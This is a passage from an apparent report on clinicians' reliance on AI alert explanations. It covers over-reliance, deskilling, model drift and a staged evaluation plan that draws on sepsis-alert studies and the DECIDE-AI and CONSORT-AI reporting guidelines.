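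Validation and explanation can also be used together. An auditor who saw from heatmaps that the model relied on chest drains could then validate it separately on patients without drains, to find out how much harm the fault would cause. Validation alone might miss the problem if nobody thought to separate these patients.

In several studies, clinicians' accuracy fell when the advice was wrong, and none of the explanations reliably prevented this. A hospital therefore needs good evidence about the model before it considers how to explain the output. It is still unknown whether a better explanation could help clinicians catch the errors that a well-validated model still makes. Most of the experiments also lasted only one session, so they cannot show how clinicians would respond after months of use. Until someone has tested a particular explanation against the same prediction without it, a hospital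 with a well-validated model has no general reason to think that adding the explanation is safer than leaving it out.

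## How reliance and explanations change with use

An experiment before launch tests one version of a system on one set of patients, in a workflow the researchers chose, with clinicians who are usually new to the system. After launch, the users, model, patients and workflow can all change. Each change can alter how much clinicians rely on the system, even if its explanations look the same.

| What changes | How | Likely effect on reliance |
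|---|---|---|
| Users | They learn where the system makes mistakes | More appropriate |
| Users | They stop checking a system that is usually right | Rises, even when the output is wrong |
| Users | They tire of false alarms | Falls, even when the output is right |
| Users | They lose practice in working without the system | Rises |
| Model | An update moves the errors to different patients | Too high for some patients, too low for others |
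| Patients and data | Accuracy falls but habits stay the same | Too high |
| Patients and data | Accuracy holds but the listed reasons look weaker | Falls |
| Workflow | Staff have less time, or one response becomes easier | Moves towards the easier response |

### When more acceptance is justified

Suppose intensive care staff examine the patient after every alert and then record whether they accept it, meaning they agree the patient is deteriorating. Of the first 1,000 alerts, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. Staff accept 700 of the 1,000. Later, they accept 800 of another 1,000. They could reach that total in two ways.

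| | First 1,000 alerts | Later, same model | Later, updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alerts accepted | 640 of 800 (80%) | 710 of 800 (89%) | 770 of 900 (86%) |
| Wrong alerts accepted | 60 of 200 (30%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All alerts accepted | 700 | 800 | 800 |
| Correct decisions | 780 | 820 | 840 |

With the same model, over-reliance has risen from 30% to 45%. With the updated model, it is still 30%, so the extra acceptance is justified. Half of the extra acceptance would occur even if staff behaviour didn't change. If staff still accepted 80% of right alerts and 30% of wrong ones, they would accept 750 alerts from the updated model because it is more accurate.

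Correct decisions increased in both cases, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would miss the growth in over-reliance. With the same model, staff accepted 70 more correct alerts and 30 more wrong ones. Whether patients are better off depends on how the hospital weighs rejecting a correct alert against accepting a wrong one.

A more accurate model also makes over-reliance harder to measure, because it produces fewer errors. If clinicians accept 30 of 100 wrong alerts, the 95% confidence interval for their acceptance rate is about 21% to 39%, so some increase in over-reliance could go unnoticed.

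### Learning, habit and fatigue

A nurse who hears what happened after each alert may learn that the system works well for infections but poorly after surgery. Of the 14 clinicians interviewed by Rahman and colleagues, 11 linked trust to experience with a system, such as repeated exposure, accurate predictions and reflection on patients' outcomes. But errors may be too rare to learn from. If an alert is right 95% of the time, about 36% of nurses will see no error in their first 20 alerts (0.95²⁰). And when staff treat a patient after an alert and the patient stays well, they often can't tell whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

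Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less closely because it is usually right. It can occur without laziness, because checks find fewer errors when a system is more accurate. Suppose a nurse takes 15 seconds to compare an explanation with the patient's chart. If one alert in five is wrong, the nurse spends 75 seconds on checks for every wrong alert. If one in 100 is wrong, the nurse spends 25 minutes. People therefore have less reason to check a good system, and they are more likely to miss the few errors it still makes.

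There is some evidence of this in medicine. *Trust in Clinical AI* (Browne, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Levy and colleagues on software that suggested annotations for clinical texts. Some users accepted improper suggestions, lost interest in the task and made fewer annotations of their own. In mammography, detection software misled radiologists when it failed to mark anything on an image, although another study found that radiologists ignored correct marks. Fortune (2025) points to earlier evidence from aviation that professionals relied on automation at the expense of safety.

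However, clinicians do not always stop checking a tool's results once they use it regularly. Developers built BoneXpert to rate bone age from X-rays automatically, but Browne and colleagues report that 82% of the radiologists who used it still assessed the images to some degree. The figure does not measure how carefully they did so.

Habit could change the effect of an explanation in either direction. If nurses stop reading it, both its benefits and its harms disappear. If they still notice it but no longer compare it with the patient, its mere presence may reassure them.

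False alarms reduce reliance. The intensive care staff in Australia warned that too many would erode their trust and cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alerts, including real ones. An explanation might help if it lets a nurse dismiss a false alert quickly, but it also gives the nurse more to read.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations are critical for initial trust and become less important as clinicians grow familiar with a tool. They draw on an existing model in which people base their trust first on how useful a tool seems and later on how useful it has proved. This is plausible, but the claim about later trust is the researchers' interpretation of what clinicians expected. The interviews did not measure change over time, because each clinician took part in only one session of 45 to 60 minutes. Eleven had experience with decision support tools, none driven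 by AI, and the other three worked with paper charts.

### Trust over 21 cases

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a small experiment that recorded trust repeatedly during a single online session with 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 vignettes (short fictional cases), each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it, its transparency and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether it was right. The researchers averaged the three ratings into one trust score from 1 to 7.

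The researchers used two sets of vignettes, each with 34 participants. Both sets began with four right recommendations followed by two wrong ones.

| Average trust score | First vignette | Fifth vignette (first wrong one) | Last vignette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5.04 | 3.56 | 3.21 |
| Set B | 4.80 | 3.54 | 4.32 |

Trust declined over the session in set A but not in set B, after adjustment for whether each recommendation was correct and for other factors. How trust changes seems to depend on which cases people see and when errors occur.

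Participants gave their ratings before they got any feedback, so the low scores on the fifth vignette suggest that many noticed something wrong. Despite the lower trust, 28 of the 68 (41%) accepted that recommendation, and participants went on to accept 51% of the wrong recommendations that followed. The difference in trust between right and wrong recommendations did not clearly widen during the session, so there is no good evidence that feedback taught participants to tell the two apart.

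The vignettes differed in content as well as position, so the rise from 41% to 51% could have occurred because the later errors were harder to spot. The AI was also wrong more than half the time, which a hospital would not tolerate, and participants got immediate feedback and points for every decision, which a ward cannot offer. The results for rejected advice are a little uncertain because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Most importantly, Choudhury and colleagues did not compare displays with and without explanations. Their pilot measured how trust in AI advice changed during one session, so it can't show how explanations affect trust over months.

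### Does unaided skill decline?

Clinicians who work with AI every day may get worse at working without it, which would make them depend on it more. Their scores on measures of appropriate reliance could then improve because their own skills had declined. Suppose a sonographer's estimates of gestational age are off by 6 days on average and a model's by 9. The sonographer should usually keep their own estimate. If a year of copying the model raises the sonographer's own error to 12 days, copying becomes appropriate.

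The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that in late 2021 introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the live video. From then on, the AI was on some days and off others, according to a random schedule. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

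The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds a cancer or at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Before AI | After introduction, AI off | After introduction, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the growths doctors missed may mainly have been less dangerous ones.

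The study's design does not rule out other causes of the decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The review *Augmentation or erosion* lists general trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible causes. The paper by Budzyń and colleagues also mentions that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully, with or without AI. The largest falls were at the centres with the highest initial rates, where some decline would be likely by chance.

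"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word. The endoscopists had almost 28 years of experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues argue against a general time trend because the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much over a short period. For the same reason, AI is unlikely to have eroded their skills in three months. A loss of attention is more plausible, and the researchers do suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the study found complacency that carried over to days when the AI was off.

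A later trial in Norway did not find a lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
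|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the rise among less experienced endoscopists while they used AI. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 times in Poland. A lasting fall as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely among the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, but a smaller one is still possible.

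Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors' unaided performance fell while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect fades once the AI is gone. But the trial might also have missed a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors. They were still learning, and their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, so normal improvement could have hidden the loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

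Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years and found that unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived. An editorial on their study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". But ordinary learning over those three years could again have hidden some harm. One study has found a decline and two have not, and only the Polish study reports unaided performance in the first months of regular use.

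All three studies tested AI that marks polyps, and none tested explanations of the marks. Budzyń and colleagues mention explainable AI as a possible remedy, along with techniques that make doctors think before accepting an answer, but tested neither. Explanations could preserve skill by teaching doctors what to look for, or speed up its loss by saving them the work of finding reasons themselves.

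The Polish figures also illustrate a problem with measuring the value of an explanation after launch. In the same three months, detection was about 3 points higher with AI than without it, but detection with AI was about 3 points lower than before AI was introduced. Although neither difference was statistically significant, the example shows that a group used to having help may be a poor baseline. If a hospital switched off explanations for some shifts after a year, staff who had come to depend on them might do worse than staff who never had them, and the explanations would seem more useful than they are.

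### Updates to the model

In the example of 1,000 alerts, the update halved the number of errors. Suppose half of the alerts concern surgical patients and the other half medical patients.

| | Wrong alerts, old model | Wrong alerts, updated model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 alerts for surgical patients | 150 (30%) | 25 (5%) |
| 500 alerts for medical patients | 50 (10%) | 75 (15%) |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

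Nurses who had learned from experience would doubt the surgical alerts and accept the medical ones. After the update, they would still reject surgical alerts, which are now nearly always right, and trust medical alerts, even though medical patients account for three-quarters of the remaining errors. An update that improves the model can therefore increase both under-reliance and over-reliance, and an average over all patients could hide both.

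Browne and colleagues use the term "calibration points" for moments when an AI system's performance improves or deteriorates and users should adjust their trust accordingly. They also recommend telling clinicians how the system has performed at their own hospital. After an update like this one, nurses would need to know that surgical alerts had become more reliable and medical ones less so, which the overall error rate would not show.

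The explanations can change as well. After retraining, a model may rely on a different but closely related measurement, such as mean instead of systolic blood pressure, with no change in accuracy. An experienced nurse could mistake the new item on the screen for a change in the patient, or lose confidence in a system that now seems to work differently.

### Drift in patients, data and explanations

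Drift is a change over time in the patients a model is used on or the data it receives. For example, a hospital may start to admit sicker patients, buy new monitors or adopt a new treatment. The data can also differ from the model's training data from the first day of use. Browne and colleagues cite a deep-learning system for assessing eye images whose use in clinics was badly hampered by poor-quality images.

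If a model becomes less accurate and staff keep accepting wrong alerts at the same rate, more errors reach patients. Suppose drift raises the number of wrong alerts from 200 to 300 per 1,000. Staff who still accept 30% of wrong alerts will now accept 90 instead of 60. A hospital needs to know both the rate of over-reliance and the number of wrong alerts accepted, because here the number rises by half while the rate stays the same.

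Drift that leaves accuracy unchanged is harder to notice. The invented figures below show the average SHAP attributions for correct alerts, in percentage points of risk, for one model in two seasons.

| Input | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | 20 | 8 |
| Low oxygen | 12 | 6 |
| High pulse | 8 | 6 |
| Blood test ordered at night | 5 | 25 |
| Everything else | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |
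| Share of alerts that are right | 80% | 80% |

In winter, many patients had lung infections that showed clearly in their breathing and oxygen levels. In summer, fewer did, and the same model relied more on whether a worried doctor had ordered a test. Doctors' worry is a good predictor, so the alerts were right just as often.

The bedside screen lists three factors but omits the blood test order. The listed factors accounted for 40 of the 50 points in winter but only 20 in summer. Nurses may therefore dismiss more correct alerts, which would increase under-reliance even though accuracy has not changed. Any change in when doctors order tests would also affect the model more.

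An explanation can change while the patient and the model stay the same. If the developers update the reference group for SHAP and its average predicted risk rises from 10% to 25%, the SHAP values for a patient with a predicted risk of 60% will add up to 35 percentage points instead of 50. Every bar on the screen could shrink, and a nurse might think the evidence had weakened.

Most direct evidence on drift in explanations comes from comparisons between places, not over time. The neuroimaging studies that made these comparisons had mixed results, and none shows how explanations change at one hospital over several years or whether clinicians notice.

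### Changes in workflow and in the stage of care

Changes in how a hospital uses alerts can affect reliance even if the model stays the same. If alerts move from desktop screens to phones, the phone might show only the risk score and leave the explanation one tap away, so fewer nurses would read it. If a new rule requires a written reason for dismissing an alert, staff will probably accept more alerts, both right and wrong. If each nurse has to look after more patients, over-reliance is likely to grow when accepting an alert is quicker than ignoring it, and under-reliance is likely to grow when ignoring it is quicker.

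Workflows can change soon after a system launches. Browne and colleagues report that the developers of Sepsis Watch, a system that warns of sepsis, presented feedback to a governance committee after a month of use. The committee then made several changes to the workflow. A reader study completed before launch would have tested the original workflow, which lasted about a month.

Browne and colleagues note that a trusted senior clinician's opinion of a system can influence the whole team. Reliance could therefore shift when a respected doctor joins or leaves a unit, even if the software stays the same. Even if experienced users need explanations less, as Rahman and colleagues suggest, a unit will always have some new staff who have never used the alert.

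The purpose of an explanation can also change as a patient's illness progresses. In *It Is a Moving Process*, Corti, Oltmans and colleagues (2024) worked with 16 clinicians who treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. They used a map of the patient's path through care to examine how the content, delivery and relevance of explanations change along it. At diagnosis, for example, a doctor might want to know which part of a scan suggests fibrosis. A year later, the doctor might ask why the predicted decline is faster than it was at the last visit. A heatmap might be useless for answering that later question even if it had passed a test for use at diagnosis.

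Corti and colleagues show that clinicians' needs for explanation can change as a patient's care progresses. This is not evidence that clinicians need fewer explanations, or trust them more, after months of using the same tool.

### What researchers have measured and what they infer

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Some explanations make wrong advice more persuasive in a single session | Measured, with lay people and with clinicians |
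| Trust changes within a session as errors appear | Measured without comparing explanations, and with different patterns in two sets of cases |
| Unaided performance falls while AI is in regular use | Measured in one colonoscopy study, without explanations, and not found in two others |
| Clinicians need explanations less as they get used to a system | Inferred from single interviews |
| Explanations make over-reliance grow over months | Inferred |
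| Explanations prevent complacency or loss of skill | Inferred |

Explanations can mislead people in one session, and people may become less careful with long use. The claim that explanations cause over-reliance to grow combines these two findings, but it could be false even if both are true. The invented results below show how, with percentages giving the share of wrong alerts that staff accept.

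| | At launch | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 30% | 45% |
| Score and explanation | 37% | 45% |
| Effect of the explanation | 7 points | 0 points |

Over-reliance grew in both groups, but the harm from the explanation disappeared, perhaps because staff had stopped reading it. A hospital that had shown the explanation to everyone would see only the rise from 37% to 45% and might blame the explanation for it. The hospital could also miss a benefit of the explanation if over-reliance stayed at 37% with it but would have risen to 45% with the score alone.

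To separate these possibilities, researchers have to measure both groups at both times. The Norwegian cerebral palsy project lasted long enough to show such changes, but it was very small and had no comparison group. Many studies don't measure effects on users even once. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 studies and lists only three that evaluated their explanations mainly with a usability test or a questionnaire, while 27 evaluated them only qualitatively. Most of these systems therefore have no baseline figure for reliance to compare with later measurements.

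## How to track efficacy from development through deployment

To tell whether an explanation has become more or less useful, a hospital needs earlier results to compare with. It is easiest to start collecting these before anyone uses the system. The six stages below show how to do this for the intensive care alert, which displays a risk score and three factors that staff can act on. The thresholds are invented, and a hospital would set its own before each stage.

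### Six stages for one alert

| Stage | Question | Comparison | Measures | Result that stops or changes the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical checks | Do the listed factors reflect the model? | Three factors chosen at random | Fall in risk when software replaces the factors; agreement between repeated runs | The list does no better than random factors |
| 2. Prototype sessions | Do nurses understand the list and have a use for it? | Other displays, including the score alone | Correct answers about the model; what nurses would check next | Two of ten nurses mistake a listed factor for the cause of the illness |
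| 3. Reader study | Does the list improve decisions on stored cases? | The same score without the list | Acceptance of right and wrong alerts; time | Net gain below 5 per 100 alerts, or a confidence interval that includes zero |
| 4. Silent run | Do the alerts and lists work on live data? | Results on stored data | Share of alerts that are right; late or missing data; share of the risk the list covers | The list covers less than half of the added risk in over 10% of alerts |
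| 5. Supervised launch | Is the list safe when decisions affect patients? | The unit's response times during the silent run | Dismissals and reasons; time to review; misreadings; harm | One serious harm to which the list contributed |
| 6. Trial and monitoring | Does the list help, and does the benefit last? | The same alert without the list, assigned at random | Unnecessary reviews; missed deteriorations; over-reliance | The gain falls below the threshold |

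The technical checks don't require clinicians, so developers can rerun them after every change to the model. For the prototype sessions, ten nurses are enough to find common problems. If one nurse in five would misread the list, the chance that at least one of the ten will do so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Ten sessions are too few to show that the list improves decisions, but they can reveal that it answers the wrong question. The Norwegian cerebral palsy team discovered this problem with its early explanations.

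The reader study is the first stage that measures efficacy, and it depends on a comparison that many published evaluations leave out. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues) surveyed 42 papers from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals evaluated explanations. Researchers often assessed an explanation without comparing it to an alternative, and they seldom tested their results for statistical significance.

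In a silent run, the software processes live data, but staff see neither the alerts nor the lists. This can expose faults that tests on stored data miss. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs). The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before they ordered a blood culture. The model had learned to detect the clinicians' suspicion. A silent run would show whether the deterioration alert has the same fault, if the hospital scores each alert using only the data available at that moment.

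The silent run also gives the cleanest count of wrong alerts, because nobody has treated a patient in response to one. It provides a baseline for how soon staff notice deteriorating patients without the alert. It cannot measure reliance, because staff don't see the alerts.

The supervised launch takes place in one unit, with a developer and a senior nurse on call. Its main purpose is to find problems, and it can rule out only fairly common harms. If no patient comes to serious harm in the first 200 alerts, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. (When there are no events in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n.) Developers can still change the display at this stage, but the count of alerts restarts after each change that might affect decisions.

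A trial of a whole alert measures the combined effect of the score and any explanation shown with it. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that compared a machine-learning sepsis alert with usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% without it. This is good evidence for the alert, but a list of reasons on the screen could have added to the benefit, reduced it or made no difference. A trial with three groups (usual care, the score alone, and the score with the list) would measure both the effect of the score and the effect of adding the list.

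### Withholding the explanation at random

After launch, the hospital can keep showing every alert and its score, but have the software add the list only in cases it chooses at random.

| What the software assigns at random | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each alert | Every nurse sees both displays, so differences between nurses largely cancel out | What nurses learn from the lists may affect how they handle alerts without one |
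| Each nurse | Each nurse works with one display throughout | Colleagues share screens and hand over patients, and the study needs more nurses |
| Each period, such as four weeks for the whole unit | Everyone works in the same way at the same time | A change in season or staffing may coincide with a change of display |

For the intensive care alert, assigning each nurse to one group is probably best because it allows habits to develop. Assigning each alert separately measures the immediate effect more precisely. In either design, the score, alarm threshold and timing have to be the same in both groups.

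Researchers should compare all the alerts assigned a list with all those assigned no list, whether or not the nurse opened it. Nurses may open the list mainly when an alert looks doubtful, so comparing opened with unopened lists could mix the effect of the list with the difficulty of the case.

The list could also help simply by putting three vital signs next to the score. To test this, the hospital could add a third display that shows breathing rate, pulse and oxygen for every patient, regardless of which measurements the model used. If nurses do equally well with this display, the hospital doesn't need the model's reasons.

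To find out whether the effect lasts, the hospital has to measure both groups again after several months. It should assign nurses to a display from their first day with the alert, so that neither group loses a list it has come to depend on.

Until trials show that listing the model's reasons helps, nobody knows which group is better off, and nurses in both groups can still read the whole patient record. Some clinicians may object that it is wrong to hide the reasons from a nurse who is responsible for a patient, but this objection would be strong only if trials had already shown a benefit. The hospital should tell staff about the comparison, seek approval from an ethics committee and decide in advance what result would end it early. Both displays should warn nurses when a blood test result is missing or out of date, because this is safety information.

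### How many wrong alerts are enough

Suppose the unit gets 200 alerts a month, of which 40 are wrong. Staff accept 12 of the wrong alerts in January and 18 in July, a rise from 30% to 45%. The 95% confidence interval for the change is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40)

or about −6 to +36 percentage points. Over-reliance may have more than doubled or fallen slightly, so two months of data cannot settle the question.

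To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size, the hospital needs

n = 2.8² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 160

wrong alerts in each period, which takes four months. With 160 in each period, the confidence interval would be about 5 to 25 points.

This calculation treats every decision as independent. But some nurses accept most alerts and others accept few, so eight decisions from one nurse provide less information than one decision from each of eight nurses. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of decisions per nurse and r is the correlation between decisions by the same nurse. With 20 nurses, eight wrong alerts each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7. The hospital then needs about 270 wrong alerts per period, or nearly seven months of data. Comparing each nurse's later decisions with their own earlier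 ones offsets some of this increase.

Small effects of the explanation itself are much harder to detect. If staff accept 30% of wrong alerts with the score alone and 37% with the list, a randomised comparison needs about 710 wrong alerts in each group. One unit would take almost three years to collect them, and the developers would probably have updated the model by then. The hospital would need about four times as many wrong alerts to detect a 7-point change in the effect between two periods. Live monitoring in one unit can therefore detect only large changes in over-reliance. To find smaller ones, hospitals have to pool their data or use simulated cases.

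Frequent checks also cause false alarms. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever staff accept at least 18 of 40 wrong alerts in a month. If the true acceptance rate stays at 30%, this will happen by chance in about 3% of months, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 32%. If the true rate has risen to 45%, the hospital will miss the rise in almost half of months. A running total over four months is more reliable but takes longer to reveal a change.

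### When treatment makes a right alert look wrong

These counts depend on someone being able to tell which alerts were wrong. The deterioration model predicts that a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning score within eight hours. If a nurse responds quickly and the patient recovers, the patient never triggers the score, and the alert looks wrong.

Suppose that 160 of the month's 200 alerts are right and 40 are wrong, and staff accept 12 of the wrong ones. Staff also accept 30 right alerts and treat those patients promptly enough to prevent the trigger, so these alerts are recorded as wrong too. The records now show 70 wrong alerts, of which staff accepted 42, and over-reliance appears to be 60% when it is actually 30%.

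The same error can bias a randomised comparison. If the list helps nurses to treat patients sooner, more of the alerts shown with a list will look wrong, and the list will seem to have led nurses to accept more wrong advice. A better method is to have a panel of clinicians judge whether each patient needed a review, from the data available when the alert sounded. The panel should not know which display the nurse saw, what the nurse did or what happened to the patient. The silent run provides a further check. If 20% of alerts looked wrong then and 35% do after launch, successful treatment may explain the increase, although drift in the patients or data could too.

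A hospital will know within hours whether a patient has deteriorated, but confirming a prediction of cerebral palsy may take a year or two. By then, staff may be using a different version of the model. Each logged alert should therefore include the model and display versions, so that researchers can match late outcomes to what the clinician saw. Until those outcomes are known, the hospital can monitor response times and dismissals.

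### Two years of TREWS records

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) tracked how clinicians used a deployed sepsis alert. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) screened 469,419 patient encounters at five US hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. It flagged 31,591 of them, including 82% of those that the researchers later classified as sepsis from the records. Doctors or other qualified clinicians could open an alert and record whether the patient had sepsis, which they did for 89% of flagged patients, and for 73% within three hours.

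The system logged these answers, so reliance can be estimated from them. The table combines the published counts with the missing ones, which were calculated by subtraction.

| Later classification from records | Clinician confirmed sepsis | Clinician dismissed the alert | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5,388 | About 2,200 | 71% |
| Not sepsis | 5,256 | About 15,400 | About 25% |

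If the later classification is correct, clinicians accepted about a quarter of wrong alerts. Almost half of the 10,644 alerts they confirmed were for patients who were not later classified as having sepsis. The clinicians may have been misled, or they may have been right about patients whose records did not meet the criteria. Early antibiotics could also have prevented the organ damage that the criteria require. So the true rate of over-reliance could be much lower than 25%.

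Henry and colleagues also studied how often clinicians dismissed alerts for patients who did have sepsis. Their sample was 2,463 patients whose alerts were answered within three hours and who needed at least four days of antibiotics (or died or were transferred while taking them). Clinicians dismissed 712 of these alerts, or 29%. Dismissal was more likely in the evening and at night and when typical symptoms were absent, and less likely if the clinician had recently used the system. A hospital that tracks an explanation's efficacy should look at the same groups, because a list of reasons might be most useful for a patient without obvious symptoms, and nurses might be least likely to read it on a busy night.

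When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when they dismissed or did not answer it. This doesn't prove that confirming the alert caused the faster treatment, because clinicians probably confirmed more obvious cases, which they would have treated sooner anyway. Statistical adjustment may not have removed all of this difference.

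The study provides even less evidence about explanations. Henry and colleagues suggest that showing the context of an alert may have encouraged clinicians to use TREWS, but they also credit the system's accuracy, low number of alerts and place in the normal workflow. They compared clinicians who responded promptly with those who did not, and this comparison cannot separate the effects of these factors. One of the lead researchers, Suchi Saria, also heads Bayesian Health, a clinical AI company.

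Logs record what clinicians did but seldom why. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians at a community hospital where TREWS had been in use for 6 to 11 months when the study began. Interviews held months after deployment can cover habits that no prototype session could reveal, such as whether staff still read the reasons the system gives.

### Simulated errors, override reviews and unaided tests

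Wrong alerts are too rare in one unit to reveal small effects, so a hospital can test staff with simulated cases. It gives nurses the records of past patients, including many for whom the model was wrong, and asks them to respond as they would at work. If about 70 nurses each judged 20 wrong alerts, 10 with the list and 10 without, the hospital would have about 700 decisions per group, which one unit would need almost three years to collect. With 30 correct alerts mixed in, the session would take about an hour. The outcome of each case is already known, and in cases from the silent run, it was not affected by anyone responding to the alert.

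Nurses may check alerts more carefully in the session than at work because they know it's a test, have no other patients to look after, and see 40% wrong alerts instead of 20%. The hospital can compare how often they accept wrong alerts in each setting. If nurses accept 15% in the session and 30% at work, the session is a poor guide to how much staff over-rely on the alert, although it may still show which display is better. The hospital also needs to replace the cases, because staff will remember them.

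Simulated alerts should stay in a training system. Mixing them with real alerts would be more realistic, but it could take a nurse away from a sick patient or lead to unnecessary treatment.

In an override review, two clinicians examine a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed and judge whether each dismissal was reasonable. This can reveal patterns that a percentage doesn't show, such as nurses dismissing alerts because the listed factors looked mild. The sample should also include accepted alerts, because dismissals alone can reveal under-reliance but not over-reliance. If both reviewers spend ten minutes on each of 20 dismissed and 20 accepted alerts a month, the review takes about 13 hours of their combined time.

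Reviewers should make their first judgement before they learn what happened to the patient, because dismissing an alert looks worse once the patient has deteriorated. The reasons staff enter for dismissing alerts are weak evidence, since a busy nurse may click the first option on a menu. If managers use the reviews to discipline staff, nurses will have a reason to accept every alert, and the reviews will cause the over-reliance they were meant to detect.

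Testing staff periodically without the system shows whether they are losing the ability to work without it. Once or twice a year, nurses could study stored charts without a score or list and say which patients they would examine first. The hospital would compare the results with those from before launch, using different cases of similar difficulty. Comparing nurses who normally see the list with those who see only the score would show whether the explanation preserves or weakens skill, which the colonoscopy studies did not test.

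A test on stored charts may miss a loss of attention that occurs only during a long shift. Turning the alert off in the unit would be a more realistic test, but if a trial has shown that the alert prevents harm, this puts patients at risk. A hospital could instead study planned maintenance periods, when the system is off anyway, although these are usually short and may fall at quiet times.

### What DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI ask for

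Two reporting guidelines cover the later stages. DECIDE-AI is for the first small studies in which an AI system affects real care, such as the supervised launch. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it in 2022 as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones.

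Several of these items would help a hospital track how well an explanation works. Researchers should report the system's version, how it presents its output, how they trained users and every change they made during the study. They should also report how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from its advice and whether it changed their minds. Other items cover errors, harm, usability and learning curves, which show how users' performance changes with experience.

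DECIDE-AI has no item on interpretability or users' trust. Vasey and colleagues explain that neither had a generally accepted measure, and that some experts doubted the practical value of evaluating interpretability. They expected trust to change with experience and recommended more research on measuring it. The guideline makes a comparison group optional because early studies are usually too small to test efficacy. This is reasonable for a supervised launch, but researchers can follow the whole guideline without learning whether the explanation had any effect.

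*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) introduced CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the existing standard for reporting randomised trials. Under these items, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used, what it produced, how its output contributed to decisions and what expertise users needed. They should also describe any analysis of the system's errors or justify not doing one.

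The CONSORT-AI glossary lists heatmaps as a possible output, so a trial report should mention any heatmap clinicians saw. But none of the 14 items requires a comparison group that sees the same prediction without the heatmap, and neither does CLIX-M. CONSORT-AI also doesn't cover systems that keep learning during use, because its developers found no tangible examples in healthcare at the time.

Following these guidelines tells readers more about a study but doesn't improve the study itself, and researchers often leave out the items that matter most for tracking efficacy. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials and found that the median trial met 90% of the CONSORT-AI items. But researchers consistently under-reported some details, including the algorithm's version, which readers need to tell whether a later result is for the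 same system.

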